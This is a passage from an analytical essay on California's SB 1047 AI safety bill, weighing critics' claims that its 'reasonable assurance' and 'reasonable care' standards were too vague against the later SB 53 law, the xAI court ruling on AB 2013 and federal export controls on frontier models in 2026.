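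Like the bill's critics, the Assembly committee paraphrased it loosely. In a June analysis, the committee complained of public misconceptions but also described the original developer as responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model.

The standard could still have been difficult to meet. Jessica Taylor, the critic who had called the requirements too strict, argued in the spring that no developer could honestly give reasonable assurance while users could still jailbreak models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). Mowshowitz replied that developers should assume every model will be jailbroken and test it in that state. He thought he could already give reasonable assurance for the leading models of the day, and he saw a later model's failure on such a test as a reason to hold it back. The bill's disclaimer about certainty did not address Taylor's objection, which was a forecast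 about future models.

Andreessen Horowitz had a sounder complaint about the wording, that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it was not. The phrase has an established meaning in auditing, a high but not absolute level of confidence. However, auditors have far more experience checking accounts than anyone has testing AI for catastrophic risks.

In August, legislators changed the bill's standard to reasonable care, which developers already owed under ordinary law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in the spring that the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Brookings expected the change to make safety work somewhat less rigorous and to increase legal certainty.

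### Why the bill changed in August

Critics could describe these amendments as fixes to real flaws they had found by reading the bill closely. Supporters could say that critics frightened people with claims about provisions that did not exist, and that legislators weakened a sound bill to calm those fears.

The first story fits the shutdown clause and the fine-tuning floor, where critics had pointed to gaps in the wording and legislators filled them. The second fits the perjury clause better, since the best-known objection to that clause was false. Brookings also thinks that misrepresentation "likely played a role" in the loss of reasonable assurance. That is possible, but Brookings offers no direct evidence of why legislators made the change, and the accurate complaint about vagueness was also a reason to make it.

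Neither story explains the amendment that weakened the bill most. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have sought a fine for a violation that had harmed nobody. After the August amendments, fines against developers required actual harm or an imminent risk. According to Brookings, the AI company Anthropic asked for this change. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with many of the other August amendments, some of which he considered improvements and others compromises that weakened the bill. The state could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before harm was imminent, so Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the Attorney General could no longer sue at that stage.

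### The charge of deliberate deception

Some supporters accused Andreessen Horowitz and Meta of knowingly spreading falsehoods about the bill. Wiener came close to this in July, when he called Y Combinator's claim about jail a "scare tactic" and accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of "highly inflammatory distortions". Andreessen Horowitz replied that it disagreed with his "characterization of us as fearmongers", a word his letter had not used, and that it was raising substantive concerns in good faith. Wiener's letters to the firms and to Lofgren do not mention Meta, and Brookings attributes none of its examples to the company.

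The best evidence that Andreessen Horowitz knew it was wrong is that it kept making some of the disputed claims after Wiener had corrected them. Its lawyers had clearly studied the definitions, yet they wrote that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The firm also had a motive, since it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. But a motive and a bad legal argument do not show that the firm knew it was wrong, and it had found a real gap in the bill's text on shutdown.

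Wiener made similar mistakes. In his July letter, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill's text at the time allowed fines without any catastrophe. He also assured Lofgren about the shutdown clause nine days after Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out the gap in it.

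## Does vague wording justify assuming the worst?

A critic can accept that a harsh reading of a bill is unlikely and still argue that vague wording makes it prudent to expect one. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, framed this argument usefully in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024), published in September while Newsom was deciding whether to sign. He asked readers to look at the bill as three people would: a company's "overly compliant" lawyer, a judge ruling on the law, and an administrator who wants to push its limits.

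In the combined argument, the judge finds no settled meaning in the key words, and the administrator uses that uncertainty to claim more power. The lawyer foresees both and tells the client to give up lawful work long before any court has ruled. Many critics wrote as if this meant people should judge the bill by its worst-case reading.

### The judge and the word "reasonable"

Andrew Ng (2024), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, described "a huge gray zone" in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, in which developers could not be sure how to stay within the law. When he wrote, the bill still contained the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. He pointed out that the bill required "appropriate" protections although leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate. He also feared that a team might release a model with safeguards it honestly thought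 reasonable, and that a few years later an "aggressive prosecutor" might persuade a jury that they were not. Ng wrote of a "conviction", but poor safeguards could lead only to a civil suit, and the criminal risk came from the perjury clause.

Andreessen Horowitz added that courts can strike down a law as unconstitutional if it does not give fair notice of what it forbids, especially if it carries criminal penalties. The firm cited a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court found a registration rule for political committees too vague, partly because of an unclear exception for "de minimis" (trivial) acts. The firm made this argument on 2 August, and it became weaker later that month when legislators removed the perjury clause.

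Supporters replied that courts apply "reasonable care" every day. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compare people's legal judgments with those of AI models. They suggest that lawyers use no term more widely than "reasonable", though they also call it vague and hard to predict. Their example is how quickly a grocery store must mop up a spill. They cite a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who found that people consider a reasonable amount of something to be between the average amount and the ideal one.

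Tobia's finding helps explain the difficulty with SB 1047. Jurors have been in enough grocery stores to know roughly how quickly an average one cleans up, but few know how an average developer protects a frontier model from misuse. The final bill partly addressed this by telling courts to compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its peers, but in the earliest cases there would have been few peers to compare it with.

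Negligence law also balances costs against benefits. Under a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Rinehart quoted a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who applied the formula to the end of the world. The commenter reasoned that if the loss is $100 trillion and its probability is 10 percent, a developer must take any precaution that costs less than $10 trillion. Rinehart called this absurd and blamed the attempt to write such ideas into law.

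The calculation is mistaken, however, because a precaution's value depends on how much it lowers the probability, and no single test or safeguard would remove the whole 10 percent. The commenter also admitted that nobody would be left to sue. Using the bill's figure of $500 million, a safeguard that lowered the chance of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth up to $5 million, and one that lowered it by a tenth of a point would be worth up to $500,000. A developer could understand the formula and still not know which estimate a jury would believe. Ng was right about the uncertainty, but much of it came from ignorance about AI and would have remained under any wording that required courts to weigh risks.

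### The administrator and the governor's phone call

Ball gave two examples of harsh government in his February rebuttal in Hyperdimensional. He wrote that officials enforce many laws as written, and cited the experience of anyone who has tried to build an American nuclear power plant in the past half century. He also wrote that executive agencies had spent two decades stretching existing law "to its breaking point". Clear drafting helps only with the second problem, because officials can still strictly enforce a strict law that is clearly written.

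In his August guide, Mowshowitz answered the nuclear example by contrasting reasonable care with the nuclear industry's duty to achieve as much safety as it reasonably can. He said that duty ignores the balance of costs and benefits, but its federal definition mentions the economics of improvements. If nuclear regulation is as excessive as Ball thinks, it became so under a text that includes the word "reasonably", which helps Ball's case. However, nuclear regulators license plants in advance, whereas SB 1047's final text left the Attorney General to sue and a court to decide.

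Rinehart's examples were the Federal Communications Commission, which has fought over the extent of its authority for two decades, and the Food and Drug Administration, which tried to regulate tobacco under its power over "drugs" and "devices". The Supreme Court held the FDA to its statute by rejecting the tobacco rules in 2000, but that was almost four years after the agency issued them. Neither Rinehart nor Ball estimated how often agencies stay within their powers, so their examples show that overreach happens but not how likely it was under this bill.

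The commenter who imagined Newsom using SB 1047 against Grok relied on the phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security", which they thought a court could easily stretch to cover misinformation. They left out the requirement that such harms be of "comparable severity" to the listed disasters. To shut Grok down, the Attorney General would have had to convince a court that a misleading picture did harm on that scale, that Grok had materially enabled it, and that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. An official could have made that argument, but it would probably have failed on severity.

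Mowshowitz offered to bet on the California Supreme Court. He also replied that if the law places no limits on officials, Newsom did not need SB 1047, because he could more easily have declared some sort of emergency and acted against Grok at once. This is a good objection to many worst-case readings, which should include only the additional harm a bill would let officials do.

The commenter fell back on the weaker bet about official guidance, saying they expected most of the damage to come through such guidance and a "chilling effect". This more modest claim was also more plausible, since a company can change its behaviour without losing a case. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar point about guidelines for open-source models, writing that courts and regulators often use official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable.

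### The company's lawyer

Andreessen Horowitz accepted that lawsuits could clarify the bill's terms over time, but worried about the period before that, "which is when the development of AI will be most critical". Ng expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to "simply refrain" from releasing their most advanced products.

The firm's best evidence came from Europe. It wrote that Meta and Apple had announced they would not make AI models available on their devices and platforms in the European Union because of EU rules. The news stories in its footnotes support this for one Meta model. But according to the Apple headline, the company "may delay" features because of the EU's "big tech law", which is a competition law. Large companies clearly do hold products back when they dislike their legal position, but these examples don't show whether they do so because a law is vague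 or because it is clear and they object to what it requires.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thought the bill was too gentle. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), based on the spring version, argued that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, however careful they had been. Weil expected the state to find it "extraordinarily difficult" to prove that a safety plan failed to give reasonable assurance if nobody had yet thought of a better one. The spring version also protected developers who concluded in good faith, reasonably but wrongly, that a model qualified for the exemption from most duties. Uncertainty in a lawsuit usually hurts the side that has to prove its case, which under SB 1047 was the state.

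Weil nevertheless wrote that fear of regulators might "substantially" inhibit open-source development, but he thought the danger of releasing powerful models justified this chilling effect. Weil and Ng could therefore agree on how developers would behave and disagree about whether it was a loss. A safety law is meant to make people abandon some work, so anyone who cites a chilling effect against it has to show that the abandoned work was worth doing.

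Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, opposed the bill for reasons that had little to do with vagueness. In a September 2024 Stanford Law School interview, *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he said the risk of rogue AI was "significantly overstated" and doubted that the bill's benefits were worth the costs. But he also misstated its scope, saying it made companies evaluate "all AI projects" when it covered only models above its cost and computing thresholds. He worried that open-source developers could not keep an off switch working in modified copies, although the final text required shutdown only for copies the developer controlled.

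Errors like these can also have a chilling effect. A start-up that reads in a respected source that the bill covers every AI project may give up work that the bill would not have covered. Legislators could not have prevented that loss by choosing clearer words, and critics who exaggerated the bill's reach would have helped to cause it.

### Weighing a bad reading by its probability

If the key words have uncertain meanings, officials sometimes overreach and some developers retreat early, a careful reader should give bad readings some weight. How much depends on how likely those readings are and how much harm they would do, as in this example with invented numbers.

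| How a court reads the clause | Probability | Cost to one developer | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniently | 80% | $1 million | $0.8 million |
| Strictly | 18% | $10 million | $1.8 million |
| As in the worst case | 2% | $200 million | $4.0 million |
| Expected cost | | | $6.6 million |

Critics would be right to raise the worst case, which has only a 2 percent chance but accounts for most of the expected cost. If they treated it as certain, though, they would put the cost at $200 million, about thirty times too high. A supporter who assumed the lenient reading was certain would arrive at $1 million, which is far too low.

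The table leaves out the cost of cautious legal advice. Suppose 40 percent of developers follow their lawyers' advice and drop a product that would have earned $20 million. That loss averages $8 million across all developers, more than the table's entire expected cost of $6.6 million. These developers would lose the money even if no court ever adopted the worst-case reading, because their lawyers need only fear that one might. The other 60 percent would still face the $6.6 million expected cost, which adds about $4 million to the average and brings the total to roughly $12 million.

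This is the critics' strongest argument, but it gives no reason to treat the worst reading as certain. It depends on how many developers would pull back and what they would give up, and critics in 2024 offered little evidence of either beyond the European examples. Covered developers were also companies spending over $100 million on a single model, so they could afford better legal advice than a start-up could.

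Even if nobody knew the real probabilities and it was wise to prepare for the worst, doing nothing had a worst case too. Without the bill, a developer might release a model that helps someone kill thousands of people. Mowshowitz added that such a disaster would bring loud demands for action and probably a much harsher law. A critic who judges the bill by its worst outcome and the absence of a bill by its likely outcome is being cautious about only one side. Supporters can make the same mistake in reverse if they count a whole catastrophe as the benefit of the bill. As with the Hand formula, the benefit depends on how much the bill would have lowered the probability of catastrophe.

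Legislators can also amend vague wording, as they did several times with SB 1047. So in June, an unclear clause was a better reason to rewrite the clause than to defeat the bill. By September, Newsom could only sign or veto the bill, so the remaining vagueness counted more against signing, although legislators could have amended the law the following year.

Replacing a vague standard can create other problems, however. Mowshowitz saw the main alternatives to reasonable care as strict liability, a fixed checklist or approval by a government panel. Weil's strict liability would have spared developers from guessing what a jury would call reasonable, but it would have made them pay for harm even if they had taken every sensible step to prevent it. Critics who objected to "reasonable" had to say which alternative they preferred or argue that no new duty was needed.

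### What later laws and rulings add

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of one of three kinds. The definition has no clause for "other grave harms", so the scenario about Newsom and Grok could not arise under it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks but exempts those made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

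SB 53 confirms that legislators could fix some of the wording that worried critics. It is weaker evidence that they could have done so and kept SB 1047's substance, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish how they manage risks and sets no standard for managing them well. Several trade groups still opposed it or asked for changes, although the committee noted that some might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. The law took effect in January 2026, and the first official summaries of safety incidents and employees' reports are due in January 2027, so it is too early to learn much from its enforcement. Even restrained enforcement would be little evidence of how an Attorney General would have used SB 1047's much larger penalties.

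A court has considered a vagueness claim against another California AI law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve topics that the summary must cover, but the list is not exhaustive. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing in part that "dataset" was undefined and that the open-ended list left developers unable to know when they had complied. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint, and held that a non-exhaustive list was probably clear enough. When xAI asked whether the law covered systems licensed from others, he said the company "must actually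 face such a conundrum" before he would decide. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he also criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

The final SB 1047 would probably have survived a similar challenge, since it too gave courts a list of considerations that were not conclusive. The July version, with its perjury clause, would have been more vulnerable. But the ruling is preliminary, and Judge Bernal wrote that later evidence might change the result. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse him on 18 November, and that no decision had been published ten days later. A law can also be clear enough to be constitutional and still leave a company unsure what it requires. And legislators debating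 a new bill can't set aside hypothetical cases as a judge can, because there are no actual cases yet.

PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI was allowed to sue partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, which Judge Bernal accepted as a credible threat of enforcement. So a company's fear of an uncertain law can be reasonable. But xAI did not withdraw its products. The day after suing, it published a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, and left it to the state to object. Its lawyers were evidently not overly cautious, though publishing too little about training data is a much smaller risk than releasing a dangerous model.

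The strongest later evidence for the critics comes from federal AI policy in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that called for a voluntary framework. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework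 covered.

Officials here took more control than the order's wording suggested, and OpenAI held back a product without waiting for a court. Both facts support what Ball and Rinehart had said about government. They also weaken Mowshowitz's assurance that the text will protect developers, because it protects only developers who are willing and able to go to court.

But the Commerce Department did this under export control law, not by stretching the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the law was not designed for this use, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review treats it as "a strained fit". The order's disclaimer covered only powers claimed under the order itself. An official who wanted to control AI models used an older law, much as Mowshowitz had said a hostile governor would, so defeating SB 1047 gave developers less protection from overreach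 than the bill's critics hoped. The comparison with California is also loose, because American courts usually defer more to the federal government on national security than to a state Attorney General. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would also have needed a judge's order to stop a model.
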